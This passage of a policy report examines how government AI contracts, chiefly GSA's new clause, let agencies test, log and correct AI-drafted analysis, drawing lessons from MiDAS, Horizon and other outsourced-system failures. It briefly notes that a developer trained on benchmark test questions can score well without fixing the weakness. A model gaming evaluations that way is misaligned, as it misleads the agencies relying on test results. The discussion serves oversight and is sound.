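For products the clause covers, the government may run its own automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. These can test for truthfulness, bias, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses.

The government tests the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for government users, as Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, an article that recommends parts of the clause to private buyers. A developer's published score usually comes from the model alone, without the hidden instructions and document-reading software that a vendor adds. The misread table in the baler case could have come from the model, the instructions or the software, and only a test of the whole product would catch errors from all three.

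Automated access matters because rare errors take many tests to find. Suppose an assistant misreads 3% of scanned tables. An employee who tries 50 tables by hand has about a 22% chance of seeing no error, compared with about 0.2% for a program that submits 200.

The March draft required contractors to provide the tools and interfaces for such tests. The final clause requires only "best efforts" to provide them. Courts disagree about how much more "best efforts" demands than "reasonable efforts", but under either standard, an agency without a working interface would have to show that the contractor hadn't tried hard enough.

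In March, GSA also treated the government's benchmarks and test data as government data, which vendors could not use to train models. This protection is sensible because a developer that has trained on the test questions can score well without fixing the weakness.

The sentence that gives the government the right to conduct the tests doesn't mention publishing the results. The March draft let the government share results with the vendor and keep its tests secret, but it didn't expressly allow publication either. An agency that wanted to print an error rate in a rule's preamble could still argue that it may, because the government owned the model's outputs in both drafts and the error rate is a count of wrong outputs. The argument is reasonable, but an express right to publish would be safer, especially where a vendor's standard terms forbid customers to publish benchmarks.

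Publishing the vendor's own test results would be harder, because the March draft barred the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential documents unless the law specifically required it.

### What the record of a session shows

Suppose an agency economist, rather than a consultant, had asked a covered assistant for the baler injury rate. In its June draft, GSA counted the economist's prompts, the model's answers, and logs as government data. The contractor must also supply a summary of the steps between question and answer.

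According to Zava, this summary covers the intermediate actions the system recorded, the sources it retrieved, any access by human reviewers, and which of the vendor's models handled the request. The agency must be able to fetch all this through a documented software interface.

The duty extends only to functions that the system performs and records. If a required capability doesn't exist when the agency awards the contract, the contractor may offer an interim substitute while it uses its best efforts to build the required one.

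GSA correctly states in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A log showing that the system opened the national survey is good evidence of where a figure came from, but not of why the model chose it.

In the baler case, the list of sources would have added little, because the answer already cited the right survey. The March draft might have helped more, because it required "complete source attribution", with direct links and relevant excerpts from the material used. An excerpt showing the row for balers above the row for all machinery could have let the economist see the error on screen. The final clause, as Zava describes it, requires the retrieval sources but not excerpts.

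The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected to the depth of disclosure in the June draft because most contractors build on another company's model and can't make that company reveal more. The objection is fair for the model's internal steps but weaker for excerpts, since the software that searches the documents already has the passages it sends to the model.

The agency probably can't demand the vendor's hidden instructions, or system prompt, as government data. The June draft treated system prompts as government data if the government submitted them or someone created them for the government. The coalition feared this would also entitle the government to a contractor's general-purpose prompts. In the final text, GSA widened "Background Data", which stays with the contractor, to include material developed independently of the contract. The instruction to leave out caveats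 was part of the software company's standard product, so it would most likely count as Background Data. An agency could still ask for it separately under OMB's guidance on language models.

Vendors must also provide some documentation if the government asks, including their methods of testing against the "unbiased AI principles". The March draft let agencies request documents on known limitations, "truthfulness concerns" and performance metrics. It covered only existing commercial documentation, though, so a developer that had never written up the weakness with tables would have had nothing to hand over. In June GSA added that contractors need not disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. Someone checking a cost-benefit analysis loses little without the code and weights, but a developer might also treat its internal error tests as trade secrets.

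When the contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete the government's data, including copies and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects confidential information, but it would also destroy the vendor's copy of the session that produced a disputed number. The baler manufacturer found the error a year after the rule came out. An agency facing a similarly late challenge would need to have exported its sessions or told the vendor in writing to keep them.

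### Changes, retirements and violations

A contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a "material change" that significantly degrades the truthfulness or performance of the model's outputs, increases bias, or weakens safety guardrails. In the notice, the contractor must explain the change and its purpose, how it evaluated the change, and what harm it found.

The seven days run from when the contractor identifies the problem, so an agency may learn of it after staff have used the worse version. A contractor that never tests its updates may never identify a problem. The developer's weakness with scanned tables would not have triggered a notice, because it was there from the start.

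Before replacing a model, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to give the agency access to the old and new versions at the same time, for at least 30 days (major versions) or 15 days (minor versions). The agency could use that time to run its benchmarks on both and recheck important figures in a draft rule. This term gives the agency no right to bring the old model back once it is gone.

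The duty is weaker if another company controls the retirement. The contractor must then pass on that company's notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. GSA added this exception after March, and it may apply to many purchases through resellers. The length of notice then depends on the developer. Zava notes that Anthropic gave 61 days' notice before retiring one version of Claude on 30 November 2026, which would be enough for a 30-day comparison. But Facchini found that some providers promise no notice.

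Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. An ordinary wrong answer from the model would rarely qualify, because the clause only requires contractors to make an effort to ensure accuracy. If a contractor discovered that it had stopped keeping the required logs or had used an agency's prompts for training, it would have to report that.

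### Which companies the clause binds

Agencies often contract with resellers, so their rights depend on whether the clause also applies to the companies behind the reseller. In March GSA made the contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed the system. In June it defined four roles, from the developer that trains a model to the company that delivers the finished product, and wrote a separate flow-down clause for each.

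Under the final version, contractors must pass the clause to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the model. Will reports that Nvidia had asked for this approach in the summer, writing that obligations should follow "the data, not the model's authorship". Contractors must also make their best efforts to vet these subcontractors and be able to show that they did.

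A developer that hosts its own model and receives an agency's prompts should therefore be bound, if the contractor has met its own obligations. A developer that only publishes a model for others to download usually is not, because it never sees the data. The Professional Services Council, an association of firms that sell services to the government, had called the June obligations unworkable for such developers (PSC 2026). It is hard to see how a contractor could have made a company that gave its model away sign a clause. But when the developer is not bound, the agency loses a source of information, because the developer may be the only company that knows about a weakness like the one with tables.

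Developers of open-weight models publish only the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, while developers of fully open models also publish the code and training data. Contractors must pass the clause's limits on foreign control down the supply chain for open-weight models, but not for fully open ones. An agency that wants to examine how a model was made can get more information from a fully open model than the clause lets it demand from a commercial developer.

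The clause overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's terms of service or other commercial agreements, including click-through terms. The coalition objected that this exposes contractors to liability for things only the developer controls, and asked for protection when a developer refuses to change its terms or release information. GSA partly addressed this by loosening several duties to require only best or reasonable efforts.

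Precedence matters only where terms conflict. The developers' standard accuracy disclaimers don't contradict a promise of reasonable efforts, so they probably still apply.

### What the clause promises about accuracy

No version of the clause has required contractors to guarantee correct answers. In March, GSA wanted contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system was truthful. Under the final text, they must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity".

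The same sentence says that uncertainty "must" be acknowledged where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which seems to be a firmer duty. A vendor that told its assistant to leave out caveats, as the software company did in the baler case, would risk breaching it. But the survey was neither incomplete nor contradictory, so the duty wouldn't have covered the misread row.

It is also unclear whose "reasonable efforts" count. A reseller doesn't design or train the model, and at most it configures the product. If the model is bad at reading tables, the reseller can say it did everything it could, and the agency would have to show that the clause bound the developer and that the developer fell short.

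Much of the debate over this part of the clause concerned politics. The June draft required contractors to follow the "unbiased AI principles" from the president's order against "woke" AI, and it barred them from building in partisan or ideological judgements. GSA cut the list of principles and most references to them from the final version. Jessica Tillipman, who runs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and called the draft requirement technically and contractually unworkable (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

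Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the shorter version would do much less harm but could still let an official "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias. But she worried about the government's right to test for unsolicited ideological content, because nobody has defined the term. These concerns also apply to regulatory analysis. An agency that wanted a higher estimate of a rule's costs could call a model's lower estimate ideological, and the vendor would have little to cite in its defense.

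Cutting the principles somewhat weakened the clause on accuracy. The June draft would have required contractors to "ensure" that models were developed and monitored under principles that included truthfulness, and to keep improving how they detected bias. The final wording requires less, but it is easier to enforce fairly because an agency can measure how often an assistant misreads a table and can't measure neutrality in the same way.

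### If the vendor falls short

Under the final clause, the government may suspend its use of a model at any time. In earlier drafts, suspension lasted until the vendor had dealt with the performance problem. An agency that found the weakness with tables could now stop using the assistant for cost-benefit work without first proving a breach.

Recovering money is harder. If the agency terminates the order for cause, the contractor owes at most 25% of the order's value towards the cost of removing the system, which is $3,000 on a $12,000 subscription.

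Industry still has objections. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, and Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, said after the final version came out that parts of it could still keep companies out of the federal market. The Professional Services Council had asked for a phased introduction. GSA made the clause mandatory for new solicitations only, three weeks after releasing the text.

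## What did earlier outsourced systems show about contract terms?

The GSA clause is only weeks old, so nobody knows how its terms will work when an agency and a vendor disagree about an error. Older contracts have been through such disputes, and useful examples include those for Michigan's software for finding unemployment fraud, Arkansas's formula for allocating home care, Houston's teacher scores, and Horizon, the accounting system in British post offices. None of these systems was a language model or drafted analysis. Three decided individual cases or helped to, and Horizon kept accounts. But in each case, a public body relied on a private firm's software, people said it was wrong, and courts, auditors or reporters later worked out what the buyer could have seen and whether it had looked.

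### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. When MiDAS suspected somebody had worked while claiming benefits, it sent a questionnaire. If it got no answer, it recorded fraud without an employee looking at the case, and the state could then demand the money back with penalties. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases by mid-2015. The state later reviewed some of them and found the system wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

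The agency reversed a smaller share of its findings, 47.5%, in a later batch of 14,454 reviews. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributes 72% of those reversals to one method, averaging wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging turns this into $500 a week for all 13 weeks, so an honest claimant appears to have been working the whole time.

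The fullest account of how this happened is in the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, a 2021 ruling by Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Lawson was deciding whether claims could go to trial, so he read disputed evidence in the claimants' favour.

Michigan received roughly the system it had ordered. The state relied on the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions to develop the tender, which required software that would "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". Another company, FAST Enterprises, adapted its commercial product to do this. FAST told the state that the product would comply with Michigan law, although that law required the agency's own representatives to examine claims.

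The agency's director received updates every week or two and could approve any change. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former head of the agency, testified that he had recommended against the automated fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice. The agency also ignored CSG's advice to make the questionnaire say clearly that it concerned fraud. It did adopt CSG's advice to spread earnings across weeks when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures.

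In August 2015, 22 months after MiDAS launched, staff told the director that it was finding fraud too often, and the agency turned off the automatic findings. The next month, the US Department of Labor warned that a computer was not allowed to make such findings. The director wrote back that staff had searched the manuals and found no such limit.

Claimants sued in state and federal court. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court let them seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. Michigan settled that autumn for $20 million, according to Bridge Michigan, and then chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78 million.

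In the federal case, FAST argued that it had only followed the state's directions in good faith. Lawson rejected that defence and let the claims against both companies continue. A 2023 appeal ruling cleared the last two agency supervisors in the case (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*), but the claims against the companies were still pending, almost eight years after the shut-off.

### Arkansas's home-care hours

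Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using a formula that sorts people into groups by their answers to an assessment and assigns each group a number of hours. Federal Medicaid officials had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*.

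Lecher (2018) reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. A group of other recipients sued, alleging that their hours had fallen by 43% on average. In 2017 the state supreme court upheld a temporary order in their favour (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*).

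The litigation revealed coding errors. According to Lecher, the company that turned the formula into software had used a version that ignored diabetes problems. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. The company's president accepted blame for the second error. A different organisation had designed the formula, so an expert who checked only the design would have missed these errors.

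The state could have found the error with a modest test. Staff had every assessment and result, so they could have taken 50 past cases, including a few people with cerebral palsy, worked out the hours by hand from the formula's rules, and compared them with the software's answers. There is no record of the vendor refusing to allow this.

Stopping use of the formula proved harder than finding the error in it. In May 2018 a judge barred the department from using it because the public had not received proper notice of the rules behind it. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the department had an emergency rule in place by the end of that week. Federal officials had ruled out a return to nurses' judgement in an email quoted in Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*. The department therefore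 had no approved method to fall back on, so a contractual right to switch off the software would have been of little use.

The judge held the department in contempt for carrying on, but the state supreme court overturned the finding five to two. In 2023 the department paid $460,000 to settle a later lawsuit over cuts in the same programme, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

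### Houston's secret scores

The software company SAS calculated value-added scores for Houston's school district, which estimate how much a teacher raised pupils' test results. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the scores made up a significant part of teacher evaluations from the 2011–12 school year to 2015–16, and that a bad evaluation could lead to a teacher losing their job.

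SAS treated its code, equations and decision rules as trade secrets. Courthouse News reported that it refused to share its algorithms with the district as well as the teachers. According to Midpage's summary of the record in *Houston Federation of Teachers*, the district did not verify or audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own.

The teachers' union sued the district but not SAS. In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge ruled that the union's claim of unfair procedure could go to trial (Smith (2017), in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*). Smith found the company's secrecy understandable but objected that the district had made decisions about teachers' jobs using a system that neither the district nor the teachers could check. If a public body does that, Smith wrote, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy"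 (quoted in Ravitch (2017), *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*).

Smith also considered what would happen if a teacher proved a mistake. The district had told teachers that it could not correct one score alone. It would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores. So even a successful challenge might not have led to a correction.

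The union's complaint was that nobody could prove a score wrong, and the case did not show that any particular score was. In an October 2017 settlement, the district agreed to stop dismissing teachers over scores they could not check and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The American Federation of Teachers said the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the standard the court had set. The union had an interest in calling the settlement final, but SAS's position in the lawsuit makes the statement believable.

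### Horizon and the price of looking

Britain's government-owned Post Office has used Fujitsu's Horizon system in its branches since 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded the money from the postmaster, the self-employed person running the branch. Prosecutors, usually the Post Office itself, took about 1,000 people to court. In the first volume of the public inquiry's report, the chair, Wyn Williams, found that managers had "maintained a fiction" that the accounts were accurate, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

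The contract set strong requirements for records. Paul Patterson, a Fujitsu director, told the inquiry that from the start it required an audit trail of "all Transactions and Events", secure enough that nobody could alter it (Patterson (2023), in *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*). The trail included the keys a postmaster pressed. If a postmaster and the Post Office disagreed about what had happened at the counter, this was the best evidence.

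Fujitsu held the audit trail, and the Post Office had to request extracts. Post Office's *Letter from BSFf to Inquiry relating to process of making ARQ request* (2024) sets out the current terms. The Post Office can make 720 requests a year within the basic contract price and pays £225 for each one after that, whatever period it covers. An answer usually takes two to six weeks. The two sides in the postmasters' lawsuit couldn't agree on the earlier prices, although the figures they discussed were in the hundreds of pounds.

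Staff also lost track of what they had bought. In 2008 a Post Office security employee asked a colleague for a copy of the contract covering audit record requests and admitted not knowing its reference number (Simpson (2008), in *Audit Record Requests (Increase In Limits)*). Simpson added that the number of requests was by then far above what had originally been agreed.

In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled for the postmasters, in a judgment that the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) has put online. Fraser found that the Post Office decided how to treat discrepancies without consulting the full audit data. It relied instead on separate management reports, which were sometimes wrong. In one 2012 case, these reports indicated that the postmaster at Lepton, in Yorkshire, had reversed a £76.09 phone bill payment. The postmaster paid the money but denied making the reversal,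 and hired a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data and found that the postmaster was right.

At the current price, that request would have cost almost three times the disputed sum. An official who looked only at the £76.09 would have had good reason not to make it, and Fraser saw signs in Post Office documents that the charges may have put people off. He accepted that nobody needed to pull the audit data for every routine correction, but he called the charges "not an adequate answer" where someone disputed the loss, especially in a criminal case. A request for each of the 1,000 or so people prosecuted would have cost about £225,000, even if the free allowance had covered none of them. By October 2026 redress had passed £1.7 billion, with 87% of claims settled, according to Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*.

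The data would not have been enough to settle every question. Until January 2004 Fujitsu kept it for only 18 months, and after that for seven years. The two companies stopped deleting it in 2014, so the archive now begins around June 2007. When the inquiry asked for the 2004 records of Lee Castleton, a postmaster whom the Post Office had sued, Fujitsu found only a CD covering three weeks. The data also had a gap from August 2000, when backup tapes failed at both data centres and a courier lost one of them on the way to be examined. Patterson could not confirm that a postmaster could tell from an extract alone whether Horizon was working properly.

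To prove that Horizon had faults, the postmasters needed a different kind of record. Their expert, Jason Coyne, went through thousands of Fujitsu's internal incident reports and notes on known errors. In one from 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote that a bug "has been around for years". Even the Post Office's expert eventually accepted 11 bugs as real.

Fujitsu staff could also get into branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office had assured the public that they could not. Fraser found that Fujitsu had tried to keep the extent of this access from the court until shortly before the trial and might not have told the Post Office everything.

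Fujitsu has faced few consequences so far. In June 2026 a committee of MPs was still urging it to make an interim payment towards redress "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026). Fujitsu announced in January 2024 that it would stop bidding for new government work, but it kept receiving public contracts, according to Computer Weekly. The Post Office has extended the Horizon agreement to the end of March 2027.

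### The same questions, four times

| | Michigan | Arkansas | Houston | Post Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What could the buyer inspect? | Rules, forms and results | Every assessment and result | Summary reports | Audit data, on request |
| Did it look? | Staff did, and managers ignored some warnings | No sign of it before the lawsuit | It did not audit the scores | Not before blaming postmasters |
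| What did the vendor refuse? | Nothing on record | Nothing on record | Code, equations and rules | Unlimited free requests; full details of remote access |
| Who exposed the problem? | Agency staff, auditors and claimants | Recipients' lawyers | The teachers' union | Postmasters and their expert |
| How long did it take? | 22 months to the shut-off | About two years | Over five years to the ruling | 20 years to the judgment |
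| Who paid? | The state, $20 million | The state, $460,000 in a later case | The district, legal costs | Mostly taxpayers, over £1.7 billion |
| Was the vendor penalised? | Claims pending in 2023 | No penalty on record | No | It kept the contract |

### Missing rights and unused ones

Houston is the clearest case of a missing contractual right to check scores. The district could not have checked a score properly because SAS wouldn't release its method. A clause letting an outside expert rerun a sample of scores under a confidentiality agreement would have largely answered the judge's objection without making the method public. The district would also have needed a term requiring SAS to correct individual errors at a price agreed in advance.

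The Post Office had the right that mattered most in individual disputes but seldom used it when it should have. It may not have known how far Fujitsu's remote access went, and it couldn't ask for logs of access it didn't know about. The contract could have solved this by requiring Fujitsu to report every change it made to a branch's accounts. The Post Office could always pay for answers, but a fee for each question discourages the small, early checks that reveal a pattern.

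Michigan did not need any more rights to inspect the system. Its staff had helped design the forms and could see the results, and the main faults were in what the state had asked for. The same is probably true of Arkansas, where the department had the material for a test but there is no surviving evidence that it ran one.

In all four places, the people with the strongest reason to inspect the systems had no right to do so. Castleton depended on the Post Office to request his data and pass it on. Michigan claimants could appeal, but couldn't see how MiDAS had produced its finding. The contracts gave rights to the buyer, and in Britain the buyer, the Post Office, was also accusing the postmaster. Similarly, in regulatory analysis, a company that doubts a figure during the comment period can't invoke the agency's contract with its consultant.

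Procedure can delay even a buyer that wants the records. By June 2024 the Post Office was requesting data to compensate postmasters, and Fujitsu began sending requests back because they were not on its new form. Ten requests were outstanding at one point (Walton, Oldnall and Cutts, 2024, *Email chain between Daniel Walton, Simon Oldnall and others*). On the form, the Post Office has to say whether it will use the data against a postmaster or to support a claim for redress. Fujitsu had good reason to ask this after the scandal, but it had promised the data in the contract, and the victims were waiting for it.

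### Was the contract really the problem?

The Horizon contract supports the view that contract wording was a side issue and that these bodies failed because they had too little expertise or didn't want bad news. Fujitsu warranted in 1999 that it would work with "all due skill, care and diligence" and that the system's components would meet their specifications (Patterson (2024), in *Fourth Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*). It remained bound by the requirements even after the Post Office accepted its solutions. The parties have since produced 23 major versions of the contract, with financial penalties for poor service. None of this made the Post Office open the audit data. Fraser blamed "institutional obstinacy" and compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

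The Michigan case supports the same conclusion. Managers there did not heed warnings from an agency lawyer or a paid adviser, and better access to the software wouldn't have added much to the information they already had.

Lack of expertise explains less of these failures than it seems to. Michigan hired CSG because it knew it was short of expertise, but CSG then helped specify the automation that caused the harm. The Post Office's supplier had engineers who knew about the bugs. Lack of expertise mattered more in Arkansas, where the mistake was technical and nobody at the department seems to have been able to spot it.

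Money was one cause of this unwillingness. Each time Horizon wrongly showed a shortfall and a postmaster paid, the Post Office received money it was not owed. Michigan collected penalties from people it had wrongly accused, and Arkansas spent less on care when the software allotted too few hours. An agency that has already decided on a rule has a similar reason not to question a figure that makes the benefits exceed the costs.

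Dependence on the vendor was another cause, and contracts affect how dependent a buyer is. The minutes of a Post Office executive meeting in January 2017 record that talks with Fujitsu would be hard because the Post Office did not "hold the power". Executives thought Fujitsu saw the contract as a "cash cow" and might not cooperate in moving to a newer system. A buyer that can't easily leave its vendor has less reason to look for faults.

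So the sceptic is mostly right about Michigan and the Post Office, but wrong about Houston, where goodwill would not have persuaded SAS to release its equations. None of the four cases involves a public body that had weak rights but tried hard to check, which would be the best test of how much the contract's wording matters on its own. The closest is Houston after the ruling, when the district needed scores that teachers could verify and, by the union's account, no contractor would supply them.

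### How far four cases go

All four cases are failures that ended in court. When an agency finds a bug in the first month and the vendor fixes it, there is no court judgment, so these cases can't show how often audit rights work. They do show that a buyer may hold a good right for 20 years and hardly use it, and that a trade-secret term can completely block a check.

The evidence is also uneven. Fraser heard weeks of testimony from both sides' experts, whereas the Michigan and Houston rulings came before any trial, and the Houston case then settled. Williams has yet to publish five volumes of the Horizon report, which will cover the system's history from the beginning. In July 2026 he said they were "some months" from being ready (Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). They may change the current account of what the Post Office knew and what Fujitsu kept from it.

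Errors in AI-drafted analysis are harder to catch than errors in these older systems, for two reasons. Postmasters and benefit claimants knew that something was wrong, because they had counted the cash or had never committed the fraud. Few people affected by a cost-benefit analysis have such direct knowledge of its figures. The older systems were also stable enough to study afterwards. Michigan could go back through thousands of fraud findings because the rules that produced them still existed. In the baler case, neither the session nor the version of the model used in it survived.

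One difference helps. The Lepton postmaster needed Fujitsu's archive to prove the point, whereas the baler manufacturer needed only a public survey.

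## Which contract terms let an agency find and correct an error?

The Post Office had a contractual right to Horizon's audit data for 20 years and seldom used it before blaming a postmaster. A term that looks strong on paper may do little for an agency that is short of staff and working to a deadline. Five questions help to show which terms are worth negotiating for:

1. Does the term work before the signing official signs? Afterwards, a correction may need another round of notice and comment.
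2. Does the agency have the staff to use it?
3. Does it reach the model developer, which may be the only company that knows about a weakness?
4. Can the agency put the results in the public record, where commenters and judges can see them?
5. Does the vendor lose anything if it breaks the term?

### What buyers have done with their rights

Most agencies would struggle with staffing. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit, covers 13 purchases of AI, made through 44 contracts and agreements, at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration. Officials at all four agencies, and at the Commerce Department, told the auditors that they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. They also had trouble working out how to test AI before and after buying it.

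The purchase closest to regulatory analysis was a generative AI tool that helped the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) draft plans for limiting disaster damage. To meet its deadlines, FEMA ordered the tool through an existing contract that restricted the AI terms it could include, so FEMA couldn't require the vendor to test and improve the tool after the award.

FEMA also used a model that assessed damage from aerial images, but couldn't share the results with its federal and state partners because it hadn't obtained the data rights. Staff noticed that this model struggled to tell types of home apart and told the vendor, but they didn't record the problem for colleagues. FEMA went on using the vendor for another 12 months. It has since retired both tools.

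Agencies did better when they tested before committing. The earliest contracts for Maven, a military system that looks for potential targets in imagery, were so vague that officials couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. The Maven team later gave several vendors small contracts to try out their products. Before production, Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking, because the improvement didn't justify the cost.

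GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they can't show how common any of this is. The contracts also date from September 2018 to February 2025, before OMB told agencies to include testing terms. Agencies now have many more contracts to watch. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) found 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI, or about 58 a month, up from about 24 a month over the previous 20 months.

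Asking vendors to describe their own products doesn't make up for a lack of testing. *Disclosure or Marketing?* reports on 39 completed copies of the GovAI Coalition's 23-question form for AI vendors. Twenty-one contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Twenty-two received the lowest score for describing their training data. Many vendors had built on another company's model and couldn't see its training data. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 got full marks for it.

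Australia's finance minister has given the Senate three reports on consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more, and none recorded a breach of the supplier code of conduct, according to the Department of Finance. This may be because consultants followed the code or because agencies rarely record breaches. The reports did not cover Deloitte's A$440,000 welfare review, which was well below the A$2 million threshold.

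None of these sources reports how often agencies used the rights they held. They suggest that expert time is the scarcest resource, which favours terms that require the vendor to do the work and give the agency something it can check quickly.

### The terms in order

| Term, best first | Before signing? | Staff needed | Reaches the developer? | Public record? | If the vendor breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
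| Source for every figure | Yes | An economist, for hours | Doesn't need to | Yes | Agency rejects the report |
| Saved prompts, outputs and model versions | Yes | Few | Shows what the model returned, but not why | Mostly | Agency withholds the last payment |
| Acceptance test on the agency's own cases | Yes | Experts, for days | Tests the model from outside | With a right to publish | Agency doesn't buy |
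| Publication rights | Yes | Few | No | Yes | Vendor loses its objection to release |
| Disclosure of AI use | Yes, if the firm is honest | Almost none | Names the model | Yes | Breaches are hard to detect |
| Change notices | Only for drafts in progress | Someone to rerun tests | If the developer cooperates | Usually | Little |
| Audit access | Rarely | Auditors, for weeks | Rarely | If the contract allows | Depends on the contract |
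| Exit rights | Rarely | A team to move the work | No | Not relevant | Vendor may lose the customer anyway |
| Warranties and indemnities | No | Lawyers | Up to a small cap | Only through a dispute | Money, sometimes |

This order assumes a consulting firm is delivering an analysis. An agency that buys an assistant for its own staff should put the acceptance test first, because its employees can save their own sessions and check their own sources. The test should also come first for a tool like SweetREX, because a single flaw in the instructions could affect hundreds of recommendations.

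### A source for every figure

The contract should require the contractor to deliver a source file with the report. This is a table with one line for every figure and citation, giving the source, the page and row, a copy of that page, any calculation, whether a model supplied the figure, and the name of the person who opened the source. If the contract treats any mismatch as a defect, the contracting officer can reject the report without arguing about professional standards.

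In the baler case, the analyst would have had to record which survey row the 4.5 came from. An analyst who did this properly would have seen that the row covered all kinds of machinery. If the analyst had skipped this step, the agency economist could have spotted the problem from the copied page in about a minute. An analyst who signs the line without opening the survey also makes a false statement about how the work was done. If the firm knew or didn't care, that is much closer to fraud than an honest misreading would be.

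The source file is useful even if the firm hides its use of AI, because the agency can use it to find a wrong number whether a model or an analyst produced it. It can go into the administrative record, since the sources are the evidence for the rule. It also doesn't depend on anyone's promise about the model. In *The DTA's Model AI Clauses*, a commentary on Australian contract terms, the law firm Mallesons doubts that suppliers can guarantee the accuracy of an AI system's output, but thinks they can check their final deliverables.

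Firms will object to the cost. At ten minutes per citation, a report with 300 citations would take 50 hours. At $200 an hour, that is $10,000, or about 3% of the $300,000 fee in the baler example. An analyst who already has the page open needs much less than ten minutes, so most of the cost falls on firms that weren't already checking their citations.

### A worked acceptance test

An agency that receives many reports from one firm can't check every line of every source file, but it can check a random sample. Suppose a share p of a large pool of citations is false. A single random check finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − p, and n checks all find nothing wrong with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one false citation is therefore

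1 − (1 − p)^n.

To make this at least 95%, the agency needs enough checks to bring (1 − p)^n down to 5%.

| Share of citations that are false | Checks needed | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 25 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |

Dividing 3 by the error rate p gives almost the same sample sizes. The required sample doubles each time the error rate halves, so catching a fairly careful firm takes many more checks than catching a careless one.

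If the pool has 3,000 citations and 60 of them are false, 149 checks will find three on average. The other 57 will remain, so the contract should require the firm to recheck the whole pool at its own expense if the sample contains a false citation. A clean sample doesn't prove that the pool is clean. A pool with 30 false citations would pass 149 checks about 22% of the time.

The same arithmetic works for testing an assistant before buying it. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist because the products vary so much, so an agency has to build a test from its own work. Past regulatory analyses are a good source because staff already know the right figures. But those analyses are public and may have been in the model's training data. Staff can change the numbers in copies of the tables, say from 1.5 to 1.7,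 so that a model that repeats its training data gets them wrong.

The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. Suppose the assistant misreads 3% of scanned tables and makes no other mistakes. A test of 149 scanned tables has a 99% chance of catching at least one error. If only 30 of the 149 cases are scanned tables, the chance drops to 60%. The agency should therefore draw most cases from the tasks where a mistake could change a decision. It should also run them on the product as staff will use it.

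The agency and vendor should agree on a pass mark before the test. If one error in 149 cases means failure, an assistant with a 0.5% error rate will fail more than half of its tests. Allowing one error in 236 cases gives the same protection against a 2% error rate and lets the more accurate assistant pass about two-thirds of the time. A failed test need not end the purchase. An agency that learned of the weakness with scanned tables could still buy the assistant and require staff to read those tables themselves.

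### Errors that sampling misses

Sampling checks whether individual items in a report are right or wrong, so it can miss errors of reasoning, which lie in how the firm combined the items or in what it left out. One such error can reverse the result.

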